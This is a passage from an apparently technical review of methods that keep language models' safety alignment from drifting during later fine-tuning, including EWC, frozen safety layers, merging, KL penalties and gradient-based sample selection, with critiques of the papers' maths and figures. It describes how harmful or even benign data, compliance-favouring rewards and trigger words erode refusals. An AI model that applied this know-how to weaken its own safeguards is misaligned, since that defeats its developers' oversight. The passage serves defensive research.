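Saving memory can weaken the protection further. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes an online version of EWC that keeps only the latest weights and multiplies the old importance by a factor γ before adding the new. If γ is 0.9, the importance from alignment falls from 9 to 3.1 after ten tasks. LoRA can also reset the anchor unintentionally. If a developer merges each finished adapter into the model and starts the next from zero, a penalty on the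 new adapter's size measures distance from the latest model.

A fixed anchor also resists legitimate corrections. If the aligned model wrongly refuses harmless medical questions and the fix requires moving the same important weight to 1, the weight moves only a tenth of the way. The penalty doesn't depend on the direction of a change, so it resists improvements in safety as strongly as it resists losses. A developer can move the anchor after testing a correction, but then the protection depends on how good the tests are.

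Using the aligned weights as the only anchor also fails to protect tasks learned after alignment. Suppose the first task moves the unimportant weight to 0.91 and the second task doesn't use it. If the second round of training is long enough, the penalty pulls the weight back to 0. A separate anchor for the first task would hold it at 0.83. Separate anchors therefore suit a long sequence of tasks better, although each one requires storing two more numbers per weight.

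### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA combines consolidation with the idea of a protected subspace. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) present it in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. (They are a different group from the Das and colleagues who built SEABENCH.) For each layer, the method computes a Fisher matrix F, takes its leading eigenvectors and builds the projection P onto them. It then splits the LoRA update into an alignment-critical part and a task part:

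Δ_A = P·BA
Δ_T = (I − P)·BA

The model trains on a loss with four components:

L_task + λ_A‖F^½Δ_A‖² + λ_T‖H^½Δ_T‖² + λ_C·(collision terms)

The second component is the EWC penalty without the diagonal approximation, restricted to the leading directions. In the example with two weights, it would penalize a change of (1, 1) but not one of (1, −1). The third limits the task part, using a matrix H that can simply be the identity. Because the penalties apply to the whole LoRA update, the anchor is the model that the adapter started from. The method recomputes P every 1,000 steps.

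It is unclear whether F measures alignment. The main text defines it using gradients of the task loss, which would select the directions the new task is most sensitive to. An appendix instead describes gradients on "alignment-sensitive tokens". Das, Borah and colleagues report that moving the model along directions with larger eigenvalues reduced refusals more, but the same would happen if all of the model's behaviour depended on those directions.

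The two collision terms are meant to keep Δ_A and Δ_T from interfering with each other. The first is their squared cosine similarity. The second is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, with extra weight on entries that change a lot. But Δ_A and Δ_T come from a projection and its complement, so they are always perpendicular, as the paper's appendix proves. The squared cosine is therefore always zero, and removing it shouldn't affect drift, yet the paper reports that removing it increased drift by 11.4%. The second term would also be zero without the extra weighting. At the suggested settings, that weighting varies by less than 1% for weight changes between 0 and 0.02, so the second term should still be close to zero.

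The AlignGuard-LoRA paper measures drift with its own benchmark, DriftCheck, which has 10,000 one-line prompts. Half are safe questions, mostly from a general-knowledge test, and half are unsafe requests from existing collections. GPT-4 classifies each answer as refusing, complying or hedging, and people checked 1,000 of its decisions. The original Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the unsafe prompts. After training on summarisation, it refused 71.4% with standard LoRA and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA.

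All of the refusal results, including the estimates of how much drift each component prevents, come from this benchmark and one model. The benchmark's safe half includes questions such as which planet is known as the Red Planet, so it probably wouldn't reveal whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The results on outside benchmarks mostly measure capability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average score was less than 0.4 points below ordinary LoRA's.

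The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its main claim is that the method reduces drift by up to 50%, but a rise from 91.3% to 92.3% would mean that no refusals were lost. Another table gives a refusal drift of 7.4% for the best choice of H. The best value of λ_A is about 0.25 in one place and 0.6 to 0.8 in another, although the stated search stopped at 0.2. In a separate analysis of how much general knowledge the model forgets, the paper claims that one coefficient fell by 20% to 38%, but the results table shows falls of 5% to 16%. A Fisher penalty on leading directions is a reasonable idea, but these results are weak evidence that it works.

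### Freezing layers

As k grows, 1/(1 + k) approaches zero, so freezing is the limiting case of consolidation. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, freezing individually chosen weights gave little protection. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze a block of neighbouring layers instead.

They located the block in two steps. First, they ran ordinary and malicious questions through each model and recorded every layer's output at the last position of the prompt. At each layer, they measured the angle between the outputs for pairs of questions, either two ordinary ones or one ordinary and one malicious. In the early layers, the angles were similar for both kinds of pair. A gap opened in the middle layers and then levelled off. Models that had only been pretrained showed no such gap, which suggests that alignment training created it.

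The researchers then refined the boundaries by multiplying the weights in different ranges of layers by a constant and counting how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. Llama-2-7b-chat normally refused 169. When they scaled up layers 6 to 14 by 15%, it refused 297, more than for any other range they tried, so they treated those layers as its safety layers.

Finally, they fine-tuned four models on harmless conversations and measured the share of 520 malicious questions that each model was willing to answer.

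| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Scattered weights frozen | Safety layers frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 44.4% | 43.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.4% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 3.3% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 7.1% |

The researchers chose the scattered weights using the method of Wei and colleagues, and froze the same proportion of the model in both cases. Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage. It had little effect on learning, except in Llama-2, whose score for word overlap with reference answers was 0.248 instead of 0.270. Freezing other blocks of neighbouring layers did not preserve safety, so the location of the frozen weights matters as well as their number.

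Li and colleagues suggest that the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety. Another possible reason is that trainable weights in the same layer can cancel a frozen weight's effect on the layer's output, whereas a fully frozen layer always gives the same output for the same input.

Even so, the protection weakened when the training data included harmful examples. With 50 harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama-2 answered 7.9% of malicious questions with its safety layers frozen and 26.0% without freezing. With 200 harmful examples, the shares were 68.3% and 93.5% for Llama-2, and 78.8% and 98.8% for Phi-3. The frozen safety layers did not change during training, so all of the damage in those runs came from changes to other layers.

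A frozen weight's effect can still change, because it depends on the weight's input. Suppose a frozen unit computes 2x − 1 and pushes the model towards refusal when the result is positive. In the aligned model, a harmful prompt reaches the unit as x = 0.9 and gives 0.8. If training changes an earlier layer so that the same prompt arrives as x = 0.4, the result is −0.2 and the push towards refusal disappears. Training can also remove the push by changing later layers so that they no longer use the unit's output. EWC limits some of these changes, because the Fisher information also assigns importance to weights in earlier and later layers that contribute to refusal.

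*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that constraining weights alone is not enough, and constrains activations as well. *Unforgotten Safety* describes a method that constrains activations directly, by penalising the squared distance between the last hidden states of the current and aligned models. The weights can then change freely as long as the hidden states stay similar. The method compares the models on the new task's examples, so it needs no safety data but constrains responses to harmful prompts only indirectly.

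### Merging after training

A developer can also consolidate after training has finished. *Unforgotten Safety* includes model merging among its continual-learning methods for this purpose. In its simplest form, merging averages the aligned weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ_new:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_new

In the earlier example, unconstrained training moves both the important and the unimportant weight to 1. Merging with α = 0.5 moves both back to 0.5, so it has the same weakness as an equal penalty. A merge can instead average the trained and aligned values of each weight in proportion to their importance. If a weight's importance is 1 for the task and k for safety, its merged value is (1 × 1 + k × 0)/(1 + k) = 1/(1 + k), the same value that EWC reaches.

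The two methods agree here because both losses are quadratic and each weight acts separately. But in a real network, the average of two good models can be worse than either. If a refusal score is the product of two weights, the models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both score 1, but their average, (0, 0), scores 0. Such a drop is less likely when the second model is a short fine-tune of the first. Merging's practical advantage is that the developer can try several values of α and measure safety at each without retraining.

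The choice of anchor matters for merging too. Suppose a weight's aligned value is 0, each of ten tasks moves it to 1, and after each task the developer averages the new model equally with an earlier one. If the earlier model is always the one from just before the task, the weight ends at 0.999. If it is always the aligned model, the weight ends at 0.50, but each merge halves what the model has kept from earlier tasks. A weight that only the first task uses would be 0.50 after the first merge, 0.25 after the second and about 0.001 after the tenth.

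## Steering updates with alignment data

Elastic weight consolidation uses estimates of each weight's importance that the developer computes before the new training starts. An alignment-aware update instead uses measurements taken during training. SafeGrad, for example, computes a fresh alignment gradient at every step. A simpler approach adds to the task loss a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour departs from the reference model's.

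### Four terms to add to the loss

In the table, p stands for a model's output probabilities, h for its internal activations, and z for the output scores that it converts into probabilities. A subscript 0 marks the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the term.

| Method | Term added to the task loss | Prompts x | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty | λ E[KL(p₀(x) ‖ p(x))] | Alignment prompts | The prompts and the reference model |
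| Representation matching | λ E‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² | Alignment or task prompts | The prompts and the reference model |
| Learning without forgetting | λ E[KL(p₀(x) ‖ p(x))] | New task's prompts | The reference model |
| Dark experience replay | λ E‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖² | Stored old prompts | The prompts and the stored scores |

**KL penalty.** The KL divergence from the reference model's output probabilities p₀ to the updated model's probabilities p is KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p), summed over the possible outputs. If the reference model refuses a request with probability 0.90, the divergence is 0.037 when the updated model refuses with probability 0.80 and 0.37 when it refuses with probability 0.50. For small weight changes Δ, the penalty is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, which is the EWC penalty with the full Fisher matrix instead of its diagonal. Unlike the EWC penalty, the KL penalty stays accurate after large changes,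 but it still penalizes improvements. A rise in refusals from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.14, more than the fall to 0.80.

The **representation matching** term compares activations, so it can detect a change inside the model before the output changes. However, it treats all directions in activation space alike. Suppose a model's refusals depend only on the first of two activations. A shift of (0, 3) adds 9 to the penalty without affecting refusal, while a shift of (−1, 0) adds only 1 but weakens refusal.

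In **learning without forgetting**, the developer records the reference model's outputs on the new task's prompts before training, then penalises departures from them. This requires no old data, but the penalty directly opposes the new learning. If the reference model gives the correct answer to a maths problem a probability of 0.20, then with λ = 1 the total loss is lowest when the trained model gives that answer a probability of 0.60, rather than 1. In image-classification tests, *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) found that this method did worse on average than two methods that penalise weight changes.

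**Dark experience replay**, by Buzzega and colleagues, starts from a KL penalty on all the old tasks' inputs. Those inputs are usually no longer available, so the method keeps a small buffer of them with the network's scores. It beat the same two weight penalties by a wide margin.

Applying the method to alignment would require some changes. It gives every example in the data stream an equal chance of staying in the buffer. If 1,000 safety examples fill a buffer of 1,000 and 99,000 task examples follow, only about ten safety examples will remain, so a developer would have to reserve space for them. The method also stores scores from whatever state the network is in at the time, so a drifted model could become the target. These scores take up a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the scores for 1,000 refusals of 50 tokens each come to 6.4 billion numbers, nearly as many as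 the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the reference model itself may be more practical.

### Why full probabilities carry more information

A developer could also use ordinary replay, retraining the model on stored refusals as safety examples. Later training could change the probabilities the model gives to the first word of its reply to a harmful prompt, moving them away from the reference model's.

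| First word | Reference model | After drift | Push from retraining on "I" | Push from matching probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Sorry | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Unfortunately | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

A training step on a refusal that begins with "I" lowers the scores of "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" as well as "Sure", even though the first two can also begin refusals. Training the model to match the probabilities it had before it drifted raises the scores of all three refusal words and lowers only that of "Sure". It also stops changing the model once the drift is gone, whereas retraining on the refusal keeps pushing the probability of "I" towards 1 and may make the model refuse too much.

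Full probabilities also distinguish clear cases from borderline ones. The stored text of a refusal is the same whether the reference model refused with probability 0.55 or 0.99. Buzzega and colleagues make a similar point about handwritten digits, where the probabilities can show that a particular 2 resembles a 3. This extra information may help explain why SafeGrad did much better with a KL penalty than with the text of safe responses when it had only ten trusted examples.

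Scores carry still more information than probabilities. If the gap between the scores for refusing and complying shrinks from 10 to 5, the probability of refusal falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993, and the KL divergence is 0.006. If only one score changes, the squared difference between its old and new values is 25, so a penalty on squared differences becomes large long before the behaviour changes. But matching any of these targets also preserves the reference model's mistakes, including jailbreaks that already work on it.

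### Preferences that arrive in sequence

A fixed reference model is a poor target if people want to keep changing the alignment itself. In *LifeAlign*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on six sets of human preferences one after another, covering instruction following, answer quality, helpfulness, harmlessness (two sets) and truthfulness. (This is not the Li group that froze safety layers.)

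Each example pairs a preferred answer with a dispreferred one. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method for such data, computes a margin r that grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than its starting version did. It minimises −log σ(r), where σ converts r into a number between 0 and 1. LifeAlign multiplies this loss by an extra factor:

L = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

For a pair the model has learned well, with r = 2, the factor reduces the slope of the loss from 0.12 to 0.005, so the pair hardly changes the model further. The paper says the factor stays close to 1 for new pairs. But at r = 0 the factor is 0.25 and the slope falls from 0.50 to 0.30, so the method also slows new learning somewhat.

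LifeAlign also replays old preference pairs from a buffer. After each task, it adds 20% of the new pairs to the buffer and deletes the oldest pairs if the buffer is full.

The other half of LifeAlign's method works on the finished LoRA update. It uses SVD to keep the strongest components, which hold 90% of the update's squared size, and then halves the part that lies in the subspace spanned by earlier tasks' updates. If the earlier update was (1, 0), a new update of (4, 3) becomes (2, 3), and one of (−4, 3) becomes (−2, 3). In the first case, the overlapping part reinforces what the model learned before, although Li, Zhou and colleagues describe it as conflict.

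A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the grades are reported as percentages. The next table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B after the last task. The two harmlessness sets come from the extended version of *LifeAlign* (2025).

| Method | Average of six tasks | Harmlessness set 1 | Harmlessness set 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sequential training | 39.7 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| Replay | 49.1 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
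| EWC | 46.2 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| All tasks trained together | 57.0 | 50.2 | 60.1 |

LifeAlign matched joint training on average, but EWC did better on the first harmlessness set. Most of LifeAlign's gain came from editing the finished update. Removing that step lowered the average to 51.8, while removing the new loss lowered it only to 55.6. Every stage of the experiment taught some kind of preference, so the results don't show whether alignment would survive a long run of training on coding or maths.

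### Behaviours outside the alignment data

Like OGPSA, methods that rely on alignment data mainly protect the behaviours their examples represent. A penalty computed only on harmful requests can miss a model's growing tendency to flatter its users. It can even miss a loss of refusals that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, as in Qi and colleagues' "magic words" experiment. More varied prompts would help, but developers would still have to anticipate which behaviours might change.

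### Selecting examples by gradient size

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026) describes a method that avoids the need for alignment data by choosing which task examples to train on. It works as follows for each batch:

1. Compute every example's loss and keep the examples within one standard deviation of the batch average, about 68% of them.
2. Compute the gradient of each remaining example's loss and its norm, or length.
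3. Find the median norm and train on the examples closest to it, enough to make up 20% of the original batch.

A large gradient means the target answer is far from what the aligned model would have written. The researchers build on Ji and colleagues' account of reversion to suggest that such examples undo alignment training. Examples with small gradients are safer, but the model learns little from them because it already predicts their answers well. Examples with mid-sized gradients are a compromise between safety and learning.

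In a sample of 10,000 instructions from Dolly, the high-gradient answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group and 201.7 for the low group. Many of the high-gradient answers were classifications or short factual answers, where the aligned model would have written more. The gradient norm therefore partly measures answer length, and selecting examples by length would be a useful comparison that takes much less compute.

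The researchers measured drift as the fall in a model's VISAGE score from that of the aligned model. VISAGE estimates how far the weights can move before safety collapses. To compute it, they added random changes to the weights in 100 directions, measured the attack success rate S at each point and averaged 100% − S. For example, three points with rates of 2%, 10% and 60% would give a score of 76. VISAGE can reveal a shrinking safety margin while the unperturbed model still refuses harmful requests, but a model made incoherent by a random change would also count as safe.

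In a first test, they trained two models on 3,000 Dolly examples chosen in different ways.

| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (aligned model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Highest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

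The choice of examples clearly matters, though even moderate-gradient examples nearly tripled Qwen's attack success rate. The evidence that models revert toward their pretrained versions is weaker. High-gradient training left the models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones than moderate-gradient training did, but this could also happen if moderate-gradient training changed the models less.

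The main experiment trained three models with LoRA on general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Each cell below gives the attack success rate averaged over the training stages, followed by the average task accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 36.7% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 46.5% | 16.6% / 54.2% |
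| Random selection | 31.1% / 58.9% | 31.9% / 46.8% | 11.8% / 55.0% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% / 61.0% | 43.6% / 46.4% | 17.8% / 54.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% / 59.5% | 40.2% / 46.2% | 14.1% / 55.0% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% / 55.7% | 23.3% / 47.9% | 6.8% / 58.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% / 60.9% | 18.3% / 46.4% | 6.0% / 58.1% |
| Low gradients | 8.4% / 60.1% | 13.3% / 44.5% | 3.0% / 56.3% |

Moderate selection was much safer than ordinary training, with little or no loss of accuracy. Low-gradient selection was safer still, but its accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate selection. Moderate selection's advantage over O-LoRA is less certain because the rates varied widely between stages (18.3% ± 17.3 against 23.3% ± 28.0 on Llama), although it also did better on HarmBench (5.0% against 10.0%). Task order strongly affected the results. When medical questions came before maths, the reported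 rate on Llama was 7.8% with random selection and 1.0% with moderate selection.

Gradient selection lengthened training by about half, and some of the added computation may be unnecessary. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate was 6.6% when the method kept 60% of each batch instead of 20%. At that setting, nearly every example that passes the loss filter also passes the gradient filter, so the loss filter, which takes less computation, may provide much of the protection.

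The researchers also tried clipping, which shortens large gradients without discarding any examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the attack success rate only to 31.2%, and they conclude that particular examples cause the problem, rather than the size of the updates. This is weak evidence because their optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients, which cancels much of the effect of clipping.

### Does reinforcement learning already limit drift?

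In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains it to imitate answers from other sources. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it keeps the model's output probabilities closer to their original values.

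Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.5. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. If the supervised data contain only the second answer, a model that fully imitates them has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always succeed.

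They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions and tool use with many settings, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, even without an explicit KL penalty, while supervised training lost more of them as it improved on the new task. A variant that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like reinforcement learning, so the benefit seems to come from using the model's own answers and not from penalising wrong ones.

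The researchers also looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. In a small image task, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for weight changes scaled by Fisher information and 52% to 55% for changes in activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure, but KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in language models.

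None of the six benchmarks measures refusal, and a model can stay close to the original on the new task without staying close on alignment prompts. For example, if a layer receives maths prompts as (1, 0) and harmful prompts as (1, 1), changing its weights by (0, −2) leaves its output on maths unchanged and lowers its output on harmful prompts by 2. In the sample-selection experiment, for instance, the KL penalty barely affected the attack success rate. It presumably compared the models on task examples, since the paper groups it with methods that need no safety data. The Absolute-Zero models also trained on their own attempts and still became less safe, though they were less aligned to begin with.

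Reinforcement learning can also remove refusals directly if the reward favours compliance. Suppose an agent earns a reward for completing every task, and one task in 100 is a harmful request that it originally refused 90% of the time. A policy that always earns the reward never refuses. If behaviour on the other 99 tasks stays the same, the closest such policy has an average KL divergence of only 0.023 from the original.

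## Why protection computed once can fail

Many defences choose what to protect before training starts. GuardSpace fixes its projectors in advance, and elastic weight consolidation fixes its importance estimates. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a paper on guard models (which classify prompts as benign or harmful), computes a safety subspace once from the aligned model and keeps it throughout fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such protection is bound to fail because the training path curves towards the directions that alignment depends on, although their theorem supports a narrower claim.

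### The alignment instability condition

Benign fine-tuning often affects refusal, even though a simple calculation suggests it should barely do so. If refusals depend on 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update has on average only a millionth of its squared length in those directions. Springer and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the false assumptions that updates are random and that the sensitive directions stay fixed.

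Their formal result concerns a run whose first step looks safe. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the aligned weights θ₀, and ∇g the task loss's matrix of second derivatives. Let F be the Fisher matrix for one aligned behaviour, such as refusal, and P the projection onto its d leading eigenvectors, which span the sensitive subspace. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the first d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
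- Initial orthogonality: the task gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, which means that the path accelerates into the sensitive subspace.

The main proof also assumes that the aligned model matches the ideal answers exactly. Under this assumption, a small weight change Δ raises the safety loss by about ½ΔᵀFΔ.

### From t² to t⁴

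Springer and colleagues replace separate training steps with gradient flow, a continuous path along which the weights move with velocity −g. Time t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. As the weights move, the gradient changes, and the resulting acceleration is ∇g g. The path is therefore

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²∇g g + O(t³)

If g is perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, the first term adds nothing inside it. The second term adds a movement that grows as t², and its Fisher-weighted length is at least ½γt². Since the safety loss is half the square of this length, it grows as

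½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. Safety depends only on x, through the loss ½Lx², and the task loss is −y + cxy. The task gradient is (cy, cx − 1), which is (0, −1) at the start, so the first step of gradient descent moves only y. After training for time t, y has grown to about t. Gradient descent is then lowering x at a rate of about ct, and x has reached about −ct²/2. The safety loss is therefore about Lc²t⁴/8. With L = 100 and c = 0.1, it is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2.

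Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. At t = 0.1 the safety loss is only 0.0000125, so a developer who tested the model that early would find nothing wrong. The paper offers this law as an explanation for safety failures that look sudden.

### Problems with the bound

The paper states that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, but its proof gives γ²t⁴. The definition of γ already includes the Fisher weighting F^½, so the extra λ counts the curvature twice. In the example, γ is √L × c = 1, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct value of 0.125 at t = 1. Multiplying that by λ = 100 would give 12.5. The λ belongs in the formula only if γ leaves out the Fisher weighting, as it seems to in the paper's informal summary.

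The error term causes a more serious problem. The approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ omits terms of order ‖Δ‖³. Because the weights move a distance roughly proportional to t, the proof has to subtract an error of order t³. For small t, this error can be larger than the t⁴ term it is subtracted from, and then the bound guarantees nothing. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001.

A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. If the safety loss is ½L(x + cy²/2)², the Fisher matrix at the starting point is the same as before, and all three parts of the condition still hold with γ = 1. But the safe weights now lie along the curve x = −cy²/2, which the training path follows almost exactly, so at t = 2 the safety loss is about 0.0002 instead of 2.0. The condition therefore can't guarantee damage without a further assumption about the safety loss away from the starting point.

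In June 2026, four of the paper's authors released a more cautious abstract under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which seems to be the title of a different paper (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026). The abstract claims only that static first-order protection "can fail", but it still presents the condition as sufficient to guarantee degradation.

### What projection changes

The theorem describes training with no defence. In the original example, if a developer projects x out of every plain gradient step, x stays at zero throughout training. Curvature still produces a push along x, but the projection removes it at each step. A subspace computed once can therefore work if the developer applies the projection at every step, but checking only that the first gradient is safe would not work.

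Springer and colleagues make the stronger claim that curvature coupling "inevitably" bends the path back into sensitive regions unless the projections are "continuously updated". This doesn't follow from their theorem, because curvature coupling alone cannot move the weights in directions that a projection still blocks. GuardSpace, which they cite as an example of the defence, applies its projectors for the whole run. Where its null space is exact, its guarantee therefore holds however far the weights move.

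A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate. In the modified example, the sensitive direction is (1, cy), which starts at (1, 0) and turns as y grows. Removing the x component of each update holds x at zero, so the weights can't follow the safe curve. The next table gives the safety loss at t = 2 for both versions of the example.

| Defence | Sensitive direction stays fixed | Sensitive direction rotates |
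| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 0.0002 |
| Projection computed at the start | 0 | 2.0 |
| Projection recomputed once, at t = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Projection recomputed every 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |

When the direction rotates, the fixed projection does far more harm than no projection. Recomputing the direction ten times as often cuts the loss by a factor of about 100. Zhang and colleagues already recompute at every step, and *SafeAnchor* (2026) updates its subspace after each new domain.

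An appendix to Springer and colleagues' paper allows the sensitive subspace to rotate, but only as a correction to the path of an undefended model. The correction subtracts a term ρt² from the estimated drift, which weakens the bound. The paper says the fourth-power law still holds if γ is greater than ρ, but its formula requires γ to be more than twice ρ. The appendix does not prove that rotation defeats a fixed projection, which is the case that matters most for these defences.

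Protection can also fail because of directions left out of the subspace. Suppose a third weight, z, has a safety curvature of 1 instead of 100, and the developer leaves it unprotected. If the task pushes z as it pushed x, the safety loss is 0.02 at t = 2 but about 15 at t = 10. Real models may have many such weights. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2 7B, the top 1% of alignment directions accounted for very little of the harm.

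Finite steps add a smaller error, because even a freshly computed projection protects only to first order. Smaller steps reduce this error. When the sensitive direction is fixed, as in the original example, the error doesn't arise at any step size.

### Experiments on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and compressed each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. They then built a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of matrix and every layer, though some of this drop was inevitable with only 100 examples.

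They also defined an overlap score, which takes the finished weight change ΔW and computes

OS = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW))

where vec lists the entries of ΔW in one column and R is the random projection. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, this is the estimated rise in the safety loss. The researchers compared it with the harmfulness of models trained on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5.

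| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
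| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The overlap score worked fairly well when the researchers trained all the weights. The financial and medical datasets scored about the same as the explicitly harmful examples, and the first three datasets in the table scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception, since they made the models about as harmful as the bad advice did but did not score clearly higher than the benign data.

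Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which a Fisher matrix computed before training would miss. They also suggest that LoRA may need a measure of curvature that the score leaves out. Either way, the score failed for the type of fine-tuning that most of these defences use. Springer and colleagues also say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's grades were 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries and maths, compared with 1.11 before.

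The score isn't adjusted for the size of the weight change, so it may work partly because larger updates do more damage. Computing it also requires the final weights, so a developer could use it to screen a trained model before safety testing, but not to choose a dataset before training.

These experiments compare finished models, so they do not test the fourth-power law directly. A direct test would require tracking the safety loss at many points early in a run. A high score could also come from a gradient that pointed into the sensitive subspace from the first step, a case the condition excludes. The researchers did not run a projection defence. They also did not measure γ, because they consider the required second derivatives too computationally demanding. But γ depends only on the product ∇g g, which a developer can estimate by comparing the gradients at two nearby points.

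### How quickly the estimates go out of date

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how the Fisher matrix changes during training. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model further on about 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. After only about 25 fine-tuning updates, the attack success rate had risen from 0% to 59.6%.

The extra safety training lowered the largest Fisher eigenvalue on refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's final MLP matrix. In a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding eigenvalue on those questions rose by a factor of 1.2. An importance estimate made before fine-tuning would therefore have given the last layer too little protection.

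This is evidence that the size of the curvature changes, but it doesn't show rotation because the researchers compared only eigenvalues, not eigenvectors. The rise may also be an effect of the model losing refusals rather than the cause, since gradients on fixed refusals grow with the model's errors. That wouldn't explain why the eigenvalues in the middle layers fell.

Two of their other experiments bear on Springer and colleagues' argument. In one, they used two selection methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The attack success rate still rose to between 53% and 71%. This fits the claim that a small initial conflict doesn't guarantee safety, though the least conflicting examples may still have conflicted somewhat. In the other, LoRA limited the attack success rate to 11.0% after training on 100 examples, but the rate reached 31.2% with 5,000.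 After the short runs, training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%.

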